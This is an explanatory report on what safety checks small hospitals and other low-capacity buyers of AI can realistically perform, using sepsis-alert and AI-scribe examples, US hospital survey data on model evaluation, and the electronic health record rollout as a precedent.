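# Safety duties of small organisations that buy AI they cannot evaluate

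## What a small buyer of AI is asked to check

Many hospitals, schools and firms that use artificial intelligence license a finished product, often as an extra feature of software they already run. Safety then depends on both the vendor, which sells or licenses the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The vendor knows how the system works and how it did in testing, while the deployer knows the patients, pupils or customers it affects and sees what happens to them. Regulators and professional bodies increasingly tell deployers to check what they buy and to keep checking it. Some deployers, known as low-capacity deployers, lack the staff, data or money to test an AI system themselves, and people disagree about which safety duties can fairly fall on them.

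An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A rural hospital in the United States has 25 beds, the most that a critical access hospital (a category with special status under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people) may have. It employs one IT manager and no data scientist. This year it buys two AI products. The first is a sepsis alert inside its electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to keep patient records and enter orders. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives, so the software recalculates every patient's risk through the day and alerts a nurse when the score passes a cut-off. The second is an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign.

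Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) report in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They expect the smaller hospitals to buy AI off the shelf and trust the vendor's assurances. A two-doctor practice with an AI scribe is in the same position, as is a school that licenses software to flag AI-written essays or a small firm with a tool that ranks job applicants. Each of them sees little besides the product's outputs, handles few cases of any one kind, and has little bargaining power. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community health centres from the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies, lists limited IT, stretched compliance teams and weak bargaining power among the centres' particular problems.

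### Nine tasks

Two American guides cover most of what a small buyer of AI should do. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is a 109-page document from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of health organisations that advises the government. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) is by the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor. Both are advisory. Their checks come to nine tasks, given here in the order a hospital would meet them.

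| Task | Skill | Data | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the product | Knowledge of the ward and its problems | Own case numbers and past failures | Other customers of the vendor |
| Reading the vendor's evidence | Basic statistics | Test results by type of hospital and patient | The vendor's full test reports |
| Configuration (choosing settings such as cut-offs) | Clinical judgement, EHR administration | Number of alerts at several cut-offs | Rights to change the settings |
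| Local validation (testing on the deployer's own cases, before or soon after first use) | Data analysis, clinical review of records | Scores matched to what happened to each patient | Export of scores from the EHR |
| Staff training | Familiarity with the product's typical errors | Examples of wrong outputs | Staff time, a practice copy |
| Monitoring (repeated checks during use) | Data analysis | Running log of outputs, overrides and outcomes | The vendor's logs or dashboard |
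| Handling updates | IT change control | Record of settings before the update | Advance notice, release notes, a test copy |
| Reporting incidents | Recognising the software's part in an error | The output as staff first saw it | A reporting system, a contact at the vendor |
| Switching off | Authority to decide, a fallback plan | Limits fixed in advance | An off switch, a right to leave the contract |

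Each row looks manageable on its own, but together they call for many different people. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a core team with a project manager, IT staff who can extract data from the EHR, analysts who can evaluate a model, a clinician to champion the tool and a senior executive with a budget. At the invented hospital, the IT manager would fill two of these roles and nobody would fill the analyst's. The Health Sector Coordinating Council makes some allowance for this by telling small and rural buyers to concentrate on a baseline set of questions for vendors.

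### Choosing a product and reading the evidence for it

The buyer first asks what is going wrong now and whether something simpler would fix it, which needs no statistics. If the hospital's nurses already recognise sepsis but wait two hours for blood results, an alert will not help them. The buyer also cannot rely on the certificate that the Joint Commission now offers to hospitals, including critical access hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that this voluntary scheme covers how an organisation governs its AI and does not validate any product.

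The vendor's evidence is harder going, because it comes as performance figures that are easy to misread. Three of them matter most for an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, and it is the figure that nurses feel, since it determines how often they run to a bedside for nothing. It depends on the other two and also on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

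positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a brochure gives a sepsis alert's sensitivity as 80% and its specificity as 90%, and both figures hold everywhere. In a city hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, the alert catches 80 of the 100 cases among every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alerts are right, or about 47%. In the rural hospital, where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, it catches 16 of the 20 cases and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 patients, so 16 of its 114 alerts are right, or about 14%. The software is the same, but more of its alerts are false where sepsis is rarer. For the same reason, the fewer pupils who cheat, the larger the share of a school essay detector's accusations that fall on honest pupils.

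Sensitivity and specificity also vary in real hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that use the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large electronic health record vendor. At each site they found the cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the other measures across sites.

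| Site | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off score | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the least sepsis, so on prevalence alone its alerts should have been the least reliable. But they were right more often than Michigan's because the model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model works better on infections that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than on those that develop during a long, complicated stay. That might favour a small rural hospital, but all four sites are large systems that first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the results don't show how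 the untuned product would do in a 25-bed hospital.

Vendors often summarise a model in one number, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. A *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled outside tests and put it at 0.65. For the second version Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92. The vendor's figure was much too high for the first version and about right for the second, and a buyer who had only that figure could not have known which version's figure to trust.

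A vendor's accuracy figures also depend on whether it counts patients or scores, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another outside test of the second version, found that 14.5% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis. When each score was counted separately, only about 4% of alerts were right, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

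Some limits on a tool's use appear in the small print. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. For that reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital whose laboratory closes at night should know about this limit before it signs a contract.

### Configuration and local validation

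In the table above, Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting but had Michigan's patients would miss many more cases than it expected, and one that made the reverse mistake would give its nurses far too many alarms. The buyer can also silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence and found that it cut the number of alerts substantially but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. These choices need a clinician who can say how many false alarms the ward staff will tolerate and an administrator who can change the setting. A small hospital may well have both, but it lacks the data to work out its own cut-off.

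A small hospital may see too few cases to test a prediction model reliably, even if it hires a data scientist. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and concluded that a sound test on new patients needs at least 100 cases of the condition, and ideally 200 or more. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis, it sees 20 cases a year, so it would need five years to reach the minimum and ten to reach the ideal. Epic replaced the first version of its sepsis model after four years. If the hospital tested the model on a single year's cases and the alert caught 16 of the 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%.

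A small buyer can still check how often the alert is right. Every alert leaves a record, so a senior nurse could review all 114 from a year and judge each one. That would place the positive predictive value between roughly 9% and 22%, which is enough to decide whether the alert is worth its interruptions. Finding the patients the alert missed takes much more work, because somebody has to search the records of everyone it did not flag.

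The scribe is different because its errors are frequent and the doctor who was in the room can spot them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that a small clinic could copy. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for two months and rated 356 of its 7,545 draft notes on a short form. The form asked whether the draft left something out, included something by mistake, invented something or showed bias, and how dangerous the error would be if nobody corrected it. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, on top of the time to read the note. The doctors found omissions in 18% of notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could do serious harm, such as an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor never gave. The method has weaknesses, because the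 doctors were volunteers judging notes of their own visits and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. Even so, a clinic that rated 100 notes this way would learn what kinds of mistake to expect. *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* describes a smaller check at a Romanian cancer unit, where two specialists rated treatment advice for 27 patients without knowing which suggestions came from AI. The exercise needed few resources, but it was too small to prove the AI's advice as good as the doctors' own.

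### Once the product is in use

Training matters most for the scribe, because its safety case depends on a doctor reading the draft. Doctors review drafts differently. Among 141 British general practitioners in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documentation; 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Good training therefore needs real examples of the product's mistakes, and the validation exercise is the easiest place to get them.

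Monitoring catches later changes, including drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or working habits change. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to match monitoring to risk, with frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions and occasional ones on tools that help with paperwork, and to use existing quality committees where possible. For the sepsis alert, the invented hospital could count alerts per week, the share that nurses dismiss, and sepsis cases that arrived without an alert. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends tracking accuracy by age, sex and race, but 20 cases a year are too few to split into those groups. Buyers may also be unable to get the data they need. Taylor and colleagues wanted to know how much of each note the doctors rewrote, but only the vendor could calculate this, and because of technical faults it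 supplied the figure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. About 15% of those had no edits, which could mean either that the drafts were perfect or that the doctors had stopped reading them.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that major vendors return some customised settings to their defaults during major updates. If the invented hospital's cut-off were reset this way, staff might first notice when a night shift had three times the usual alarms or, worse, none. The Council calls a check of settings after every update "non-negotiable" and wants vendors to give 30 days' notice of routine changes and 72 hours' notice of urgent security fixes. It also recommends trying updates on a separate copy of critical systems, but acknowledges that this requires money and staff time. Of all nine tasks, checking settings after updates may give a small buyer the most benefit for the effort, because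 it needs a written list of the settings and an hour of the IT manager's time.

An incident report is a staff member's written account of an error, near miss or harm. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want hospitals to record AI errors in their existing reporting systems, then send the reports, without names, to an outside body that can look for patterns across many hospitals. Staff first have to notice that software played a part. A wrong dose in a signed note looks like the doctor's mistake unless the hospital has kept the AI scribe's original draft.

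The last task is easy to postpone, but CHAI advises health centres to set the conditions for retiring a tool in advance. This advice is especially sound for the sepsis alert. Nurses who have relied on it for two years may have stopped screening patients by hand, and the hospital would have to restore that habit before it could safely turn the alert off.

### The electronic health record as a precedent

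American hospitals faced a similar problem with electronic health records (EHRs). After Congress passed a law in 2009 that paid hospitals to adopt EHRs, thousands of them, many small and short of technical staff, bought complex software that they had not built and had to configure themselves. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, describe the "technology-induced errors" that researchers then found. These errors arise from the software's design, customisation, upkeep or fit with daily work, and conventional testing missed them because they appeared only under the pressure of real care. They also list failing to establish that an algorithm is valid for the site among the known mistakes in buying AI. AI is harder for a buyer to check than an EHR, because a wrong dose in an EHR can be seen on a single screen, while a badly set sepsis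 alert can be detected only over many patients.

Evidence on who carries out these nine tasks, and how well, is scattered across surveys of hospitals, federal evaluations of the EHR programme, staff reports of incidents, researchers' tests of products in use, vendors' contracts, statutes, and a few pilot schemes that lend expertise to small sites. Most of it comes from health care. Schools and small firms buy on much the same terms, but far fewer people have studied what happens after they buy.

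## What hospitals say about who checks their AI

The fullest evidence on who checks bought AI comes from a survey that hospitals answer about themselves. Every year the American Hospital Association, the main trade body for US hospitals, sends an IT survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not. It asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, complete it. The federal government's health IT office funds the survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of answers for that office in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

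In 2023, 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals replied to the survey, a response rate of 58%. In 2024, 2,253 replied, or 51%. The researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, based on size, ownership, region and similar traits. This corrects for having too few small rural hospitals in the sample, for example, but not for any difference between the small rural hospitals that replied and those that were too stretched to answer.

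The questions in those two years were mainly about predictive AI, meaning models that score a person's risk of something, such as sepsis or a missed appointment. Hospitals that used such models were asked what share of them "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". They answered separately for accuracy, for bias and, from 2024, for evaluation or monitoring after launch, choosing from all, most, some, few, none and "don't know".

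| Answer in 2024, among hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or few models | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| None | about 3% | about 5% | about 3% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

The "none" row is what remains after subtracting the published answers. Very few hospitals reported checking nothing, and at least four times as many did not know. That is worrying, because the person answering presumably knows the most about the hospital's IT. A parent company may have tested the models, but if so, the hospital's own IT chief had not learned the result.

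### Why the same survey gives both 61% and 80%

Two analyses of the 2023 answers reported very different rates of evaluation. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* in January 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, they found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, and they called the results "concerning". Chang and colleagues reported 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

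The figures differ because the two studies set different thresholds for counting a hospital as having checked its models. Chang and colleagues' 80% includes every hospital that had checked any of its models, combining the 63% that had checked all or most with the 17% that had checked some or few. Nong's 61% is close to the 63%, and her 44% for bias exactly matches Chang and colleagues' figure for all or most models. A hospital that had tested one of its ten models would therefore be in the 80% but not in the 61%. The two-point gap between 61% and 63% probably reflects small differences in which hospitals each team counted.

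The "all or most" measure is the better guide to routine practice, though neither measure shows whether hospitals checked their riskiest model. Nong and her colleagues found that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local evaluation than those using them for billing or outpatient follow-up. They suggested that hospitals may wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk.

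The choice of measure also matters when comparing types of hospital. Chang and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix table without stating which measure they used, but it must be "all or most" rather than "any model". In the table, 41% of independent hospitals and 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems evaluated for accuracy in 2024. Every hospital belongs to one of these groups, so the national figure must fall between those percentages, which rules out the "any model" total of 82% but not the "all or most" total of 71%. The same test identifies the measure used for bias and for monitoring.

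### Independent hospitals and members of systems

The table below gives the 2024 results. The first column covers all hospitals of each type, and the other columns cover only those that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Checked all or most models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
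| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customer of the leading EHR vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another EHR vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system matters more than its size. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds trailed those with more than 400 by nine points on accuracy (65% against 74%), while independent hospitals trailed system members by 35. A 25-bed hospital in a large system can use the system's analysts, but an independent 150-bed hospital has to find its own.

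The gap between system members and independent hospitals also grew. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that had checked most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Critical access hospitals stayed at 59%. The 2024 figure for independent hospitals is based on only about 170 that use predictive AI, so it could be off by about seven points either way. Their small decline may be due to chance, but the 35-point gap is far too large to be explained that way. The national improvement therefore came from hospitals in systems.

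Independent hospitals use less AI, so they are still about as likely as system members to have mostly unchecked models. Out of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 use predictive models, and about 22 of the 100 have not checked most of their models for accuracy or do not know whether they have. Out of every 100 system members, 86 use predictive models, and about 21 of the 100 have not checked most of them or do not know. Since systems own more than two-thirds of US hospitals, they also own about two-thirds of the hospitals in this group. Unlike independent hospitals, many of these have a parent with the means to do better.

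The for-profit row looks odd because hospitals report checking for bias as often as for accuracy. The figure is 83% for both, and in 2023 it was 85% for both. In every other group, hospitals check for bias less often than for accuracy, by 7 to 16 points, as one would expect, since bias is harder to test for. One likely explanation is that a few large chains gave the same answer on behalf of all their hospitals. If so, the figure reflects what a few head offices reported, not what happens in about 150 separate hospitals.

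### Who supplies the models and who answers for them

Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% used models from their EHR vendor, 52% used models from another company and 50% used models they described as self-developed. Many used more than one source. Critical access hospitals were the most likely to use their EHR vendor's models, at 90%. Among independent hospitals, 23% used self-developed models, compared with 55% of hospitals that belonged to a health system.

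Nong and her colleagues found that hospitals which build models also evaluate them more often, probably because both jobs need the same skills. Nong told Healthcare Dive that resources were the "critical necessary component" for consistent evaluation. The survey had no question about why hospitals skip evaluation. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team thought possible: cost, lack of technical skill, no financial reward, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires testing. A grant or a shared analyst would help with cost and skill, but would do little for a hospital that sees no need to test.

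Customers of Epic, the leading EHR vendor, check their models far more often than customers of its rivals (80% against 52% for accuracy). These figures are not adjusted for differences between the hospitals that buy each product, so a small hospital with a less common EHR would not necessarily check its models more often if it switched to Epic.

In 2024 the survey also asked who in the hospital or health system was accountable for evaluating models. Respondents could tick several answers: 66% chose a committee for predictive AI, 60% department heads, 56% an existing committee such as the one for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Another 3% ticked "none of the above". Three-quarters named more than one party, and 38% named four or five.

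Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check quantitative models. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because banks give the three groups different jobs, whereas a hospital that ticks four boxes may have four parties who each expect another to do the work. The party accountable for a check may also not be the one that carries it out. The list had no box for a data analyst or the vendor, so a hospital that relied entirely on the vendor's tests would still have to name someone inside the hospital.

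### Generative AI arrives faster than the checks

Generative AI, which writes text and includes ambient scribes, spread while hospitals were still working out how to test predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers of 2,174 hospitals and found that 31.5% had generative AI working inside their EHR and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The share already using it was 16.3% among independent hospitals and 38.5% among system members, but this difference almost vanished after adjusting for EHR vendor, experience with predictive AI and other hospital traits.

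The study also examined whether the hospitals that adopted predictive models first were more careful with them. It counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital had applied to most or all of its predictive models. About a third of hospitals with predictive models had applied none of them that widely. This result is slightly worse than the federal brief's, partly because the study also included hospitals whose models run outside the EHR.

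| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Share of these hospitals | Already using generative AI in the EHR | Planning to within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did no checking were often not interested in generative AI. Among interested hospitals, those with all three checks were more likely to be waiting a year than those with one. After adjustment, they were 12 percentage points less likely to have been early users. Everson and colleagues read this as caution: hospitals with a habit of testing wanted to see more evidence. Hospitals that used their EHR vendor's predictive models were 22 points more likely to be early users than hospitals that got their models elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the vendor and the money to buy matter more to adoption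 than the ability to evaluate. Their evidence is indirect, since it compares checks on predictive models with purchases of generative ones, and a hospital could be lax about the first and strict about the second. It also comes from a single year, so it cannot establish cause.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, 69% used predictive AI and 73% used ambient scribes. The generative AI figure includes tools that run outside the EHR, which the 2024 study left out. Counting only tools inside the EHR, generative AI use rose from 31.5% to 61% in a year.

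In the survey, critical access hospitals were still less likely than others to use predictive AI, by 8 points after adjustment, but there was no significant difference for generative AI. Some small hospitals that never bought a sepsis model now use an AI scribe. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had at least one tool from a company other than their EHR vendor, compared with 68% of those using predictive AI, so a small hospital may now have several vendors to question. The average hospital that used AI reported about nine of the sixteen uses listed, and somebody has to configure each one, monitor it and check it after updates.

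The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked the evaluation questions separately about predictive and generative AI for the first time. It also asked hospitals for what share of their tools they have information on development, testing and intended use, which is close to asking what the vendor has told them. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers to these questions, so their study shows how many hospitals have a scribe but not how many have tested one.

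Those answers will need careful reading when they appear. The questionnaire's examples of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity for predictive models, and "usefulness of generated text" for generative AI. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they liked the scribe could reasonably tick the accuracy box, even though a doctor can find a draft useful and still miss an invented instruction in it. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept this wording in this year's survey, which also asks for the first time whether a sepsis algorithm is in routine use.

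### What an answer on the form leaves open

A hospital can say it has evaluated a model without having done it well. One respondent may have studied several hundred past cases and another spent an afternoon with the vendor's dashboard, but both used the hospital's own data and would give the same survey answer.

Among critical access hospitals that use predictive AI, 59% say they have evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy. Some models are easy to check, since even a small hospital has plenty of missed appointments to compare with predictions. But by the standard of Collins and colleagues, a small hospital sees too few cases of a condition such as sepsis to test a model soundly on its own patients alone. This suggests that many of the reported evaluations were limited or done elsewhere.

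A parent system could have done the checking, since the question asks about data from "your hospital or health system". Answers about where models come from also suggest that parent systems may be involved. About 44% of critical access hospitals with predictive AI say they use self-developed models, which very few hospitals of that size could build. More likely, a parent system built them or staff adjusted a commercial product. Richwine and colleagues suspect that many "self-developed" tools in the 2025 survey are adjusted commercial products. The label there could cover little more than rewriting the instructions given to a commercial model.

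A test by the parent is useful, but its results may not apply to every hospital in the system. If the parent pooled the records of a city hospital and six rural ones, the city patients would dominate the result. The sepsis model's false alarm rate varied widely between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, and it could vary as much between hospitals within one system. The survey does not show whether a rural hospital has seen its own results or only an average for the whole system.

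The survey also cannot rule out that the vendor did the evaluation. If the EHR vendor ran its standard report on the hospital's records and sent back a score, the hospital could honestly report a local evaluation. That might be good work, and for a small buyer it may be the only practical kind. But the party with the most to gain from a good result would have produced it, and the survey would count it alongside an independent study.

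The figures are also likely to overstate how well hospitals check their AI, because the person who fills in the form often shares responsibility for the models and no one verifies the answers. Hospitals that ignore AI governance may also be less likely to answer a survey about it. These problems affect the comparison between independent hospitals and system members less than they affect the totals, unless system members exaggerate much more than independents do. That is possible for some chains, given the uniform answers from for-profit hospitals.

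### Clinics that the survey does not reach

The survey covers only hospitals, so it leaves out dentists, nursing homes and doctors' practices that buy an AI scribe on a monthly subscription. Everson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 31% of family physicians said they used AI for clerical work such as drafting messages and notes, but this figure doesn't show whether anyone had tested the tools.

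Community health centres, which treat many patients on low incomes, are slightly better documented, though the evidence so far is mostly testimony. When the Coalition for Health AI and the centres' national association announced their partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that they planned to survey AI use among the centres. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF 2025) held three focus groups between August and October 2024 with leaders of clinics, hospitals, health plans and community organisations, who named cost, staff shortages and fear of liability as the main obstacles.

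Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* gives the most detailed account, which is of North Country HealthCare, a group of 13 small rural clinics in northern Arizona. Its clinicians had started using free versions of ChatGPT and an AI scribe on their own, learning from online tutorials. Jennifer Cortes, a doctor there, decided the group needed an official tool and some rules, since staff would use AI anyway. She won North Country a place in a Duke University network that helps small sites adopt AI, and the group and the network planned to pilot a scribe at one clinic in 2025.

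Most of what delayed the pilot had little to do with AI. The clinics lost their internet connection almost daily. The company behind their EHR was ending support for the version they used, so they faced a year of moving to another. The chief information officer and the compliance director, the two people who would most naturally have checked the scribe, both left after the project began. When Cortes and her colleagues started on rules for AI, they found that they first had to fix their general rules for handling data.

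No hospital survey would detect the first stage of this story, when individual clinicians used free tools before the organisation had bought anything. An IT chief might have answered "no AI in use" because the organisation had bought none, even though clinicians were already using it for patients' notes.

North Country was also probably better placed than most. It had a doctor willing to lead the work, and the network chose it and four others from a competitive field. Mark Sendak, who co-leads the network, estimated that at least 90% of the country's 1,600 community health centres and 6,000 hospitals lack the expertise and infrastructure to do this work. His figure is a guess, and he wants public money for such help. It is also hard to reconcile with the 71% of AI-using hospitals that report checking most of their models for accuracy. Both figures could be right if parent systems or vendors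 do much of the checking that hospitals report, or if much of it falls short of what Sendak would count as a check.

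## What the US rollout of electronic health records showed

Sendak's call for public money has a precedent. After 2009 the United States paid hospitals and doctors to give up paper charts, authorised independent bodies to test the software, and funded local advisers for the practices that found the change hardest. Electronic health records reached almost every hospital within about seven years. The government did far less to check whether the software was safe once a particular hospital had set it up.

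### Paying for the software, then for its use

The payments came from the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, put them at more than $30 billion. Perez (2026), in *AI, the healthcare industry’s private-sector-led revolution*, quotes an estimate of $36 billion for a programme that officials first expected to cost $27 billion.

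To collect the payments, a provider had to buy a certified product and then show "meaningful use" of it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that funds the hospital survey, ran the certification scheme. Meaningful use came in three stages: recording and sharing data, then better clinical processes, then better outcomes. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), an official study of the help that small practices received, reports that in 2012 a clinician in the first stage had to meet 15 compulsory objectives and five more from a menu of ten, and report six measures of clinical quality. Many objectives concerned activity, so a clinician had to switch on drug-interaction checks, for instance, but did not have to show that the warnings were the right ones.

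Medicare paid physicians up to $44,000 each over five years. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid up to $63,750 over six. A third of that, $21,250, came at the start, for committing to adopt, install or upgrade a certified system, before the clinician had shown any meaningful use. Each later year in which they did show it brought $8,500. Alexandre, Monestime and Alexandre (2024), in *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records*, followed 8,415 clinicians in Florida who took the first payment. Only 42% went on to show meaningful use. The share fell from 57% of those who joined in 2011 to 19% of those who joined in 2016, though the late joiners also had less time, since the scheme stopped paying first-time claims in 2018. Many clinicians evidently took the first payment for software they never used fully, or whose use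 they never thought worth reporting.

After the initial rewards, Medicare began in 2015 to cut payments to hospitals and doctors who could not show meaningful use of electronic health records. A small practice that disliked the available products therefore lost Medicare income if it waited. A practice that puts off buying an AI scribe today faces no such penalty.

### Who adopted and who fell behind

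Fewer than 4% of office-based physicians had a fully functional EHR in 2007. According to figures ONC sent to Congress in 2016, reported in Health IT Answers' *ONC Report to Congress on Health IT Progress*, 96% of hospitals had adopted an EHR, up from 9% in 2008, and so had 75% of practices. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise since 2008 of 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among physicians. Its figures count any system with a basic set of functions up to 2013 and certified systems from 2014, but the rise is too large for this change to matter much.

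The low rate of adoption among psychiatric hospitals shows how much the incentive payments mattered. Congress left these hospitals out of the payments, and HealthExec's *ONC survey* reports that only 15% of them had an EHR in 2015, compared with 84% of general hospitals. Children's hospitals, which could claim from Medicaid, were at 55%. Psychiatric hospitals differ from general ones in other ways, and some would probably have been slow to adopt EHRs anyway.

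Small and rural hospitals were late to adopt electronic health records, but most eventually did. Gulamali and colleagues note that by 2017, 93% of small rural hospitals and 99% of large ones had certified software. Doctors' offices were further behind, and in 2021 more than a fifth of them still lacked software certified to the 2015 standard.

By then the larger differences lay in what providers could do with their systems. Barker and colleagues looked at four abilities: finding, sending, receiving and integrating patient records from elsewhere. In 2023, 70% of hospitals used all four at least sometimes, compared with 16% of office-based physicians in 2021, and providers with more resources did better. In the Florida study, poverty held practices back but remoteness apparently did not, contrary to the usual picture of rural disadvantage. Clinicians in rural counties had 80% higher odds of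 showing meaningful use than those in urban ones, after adjustment for other traits, while those in poor counties had 32% lower odds than those in better-off ones.

AI adoption may follow the same course. If it does, nearly all hospitals will soon own a sepsis model or an AI scribe, but only some will be able to configure it. Counting the hospitals that own one will then reveal little about the gap between large and small hospitals.

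### What certification tested

Suppose the invented 25-bed hospital bought its EHR in 2012. Before the sale, the vendor declared that its product met the federal criteria and submitted it to a body that ONC had authorised. The tester gave the software tasks such as looking up a drug by its standard code, recording who had opened a chart or warning about a drug interaction. If the software passed, it joined the list of certified products, and the hospital could buy it and claim its incentive.

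When installing an EHR, most hospitals also bought a commercial medication database, which holds the rules behind drug alerts, and built it into the system. Each hospital decided which of those alerts its doctors would see. It could switch off warnings about doses too high for a patient with failing kidneys, perhaps because too many earlier trivial alerts had annoyed the staff, and its software would still be certified.

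| Step | Who did it | Who checked it from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the product | Vendor | An authorised body, against federal criteria |
| Choosing which alerts to show | Hospital, often with the vendor's help | Nobody under the certification scheme |
| Daily use | Hospital staff | Government auditors, for some payment claims |
| Performance at customers' sites | Vendor, in later years | Certifying bodies, which received the vendor's plans and results |

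Co and colleagues attribute the gap in the second row to logistics, since nobody could have tested every hospital's version of every product. That is a reasonable defence of the scheme's design, but the omission was serious because hospitals' choices of settings affected the safety of drug ordering far more than the brand of EHR did.

Certification covered some aspects of safety. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule that has just cut the scheme back, lists "safety-enhanced design" and a "quality management system" among the certification criteria. Both concern how the vendor designs and develops its product, so they too apply before any hospital has installed it.

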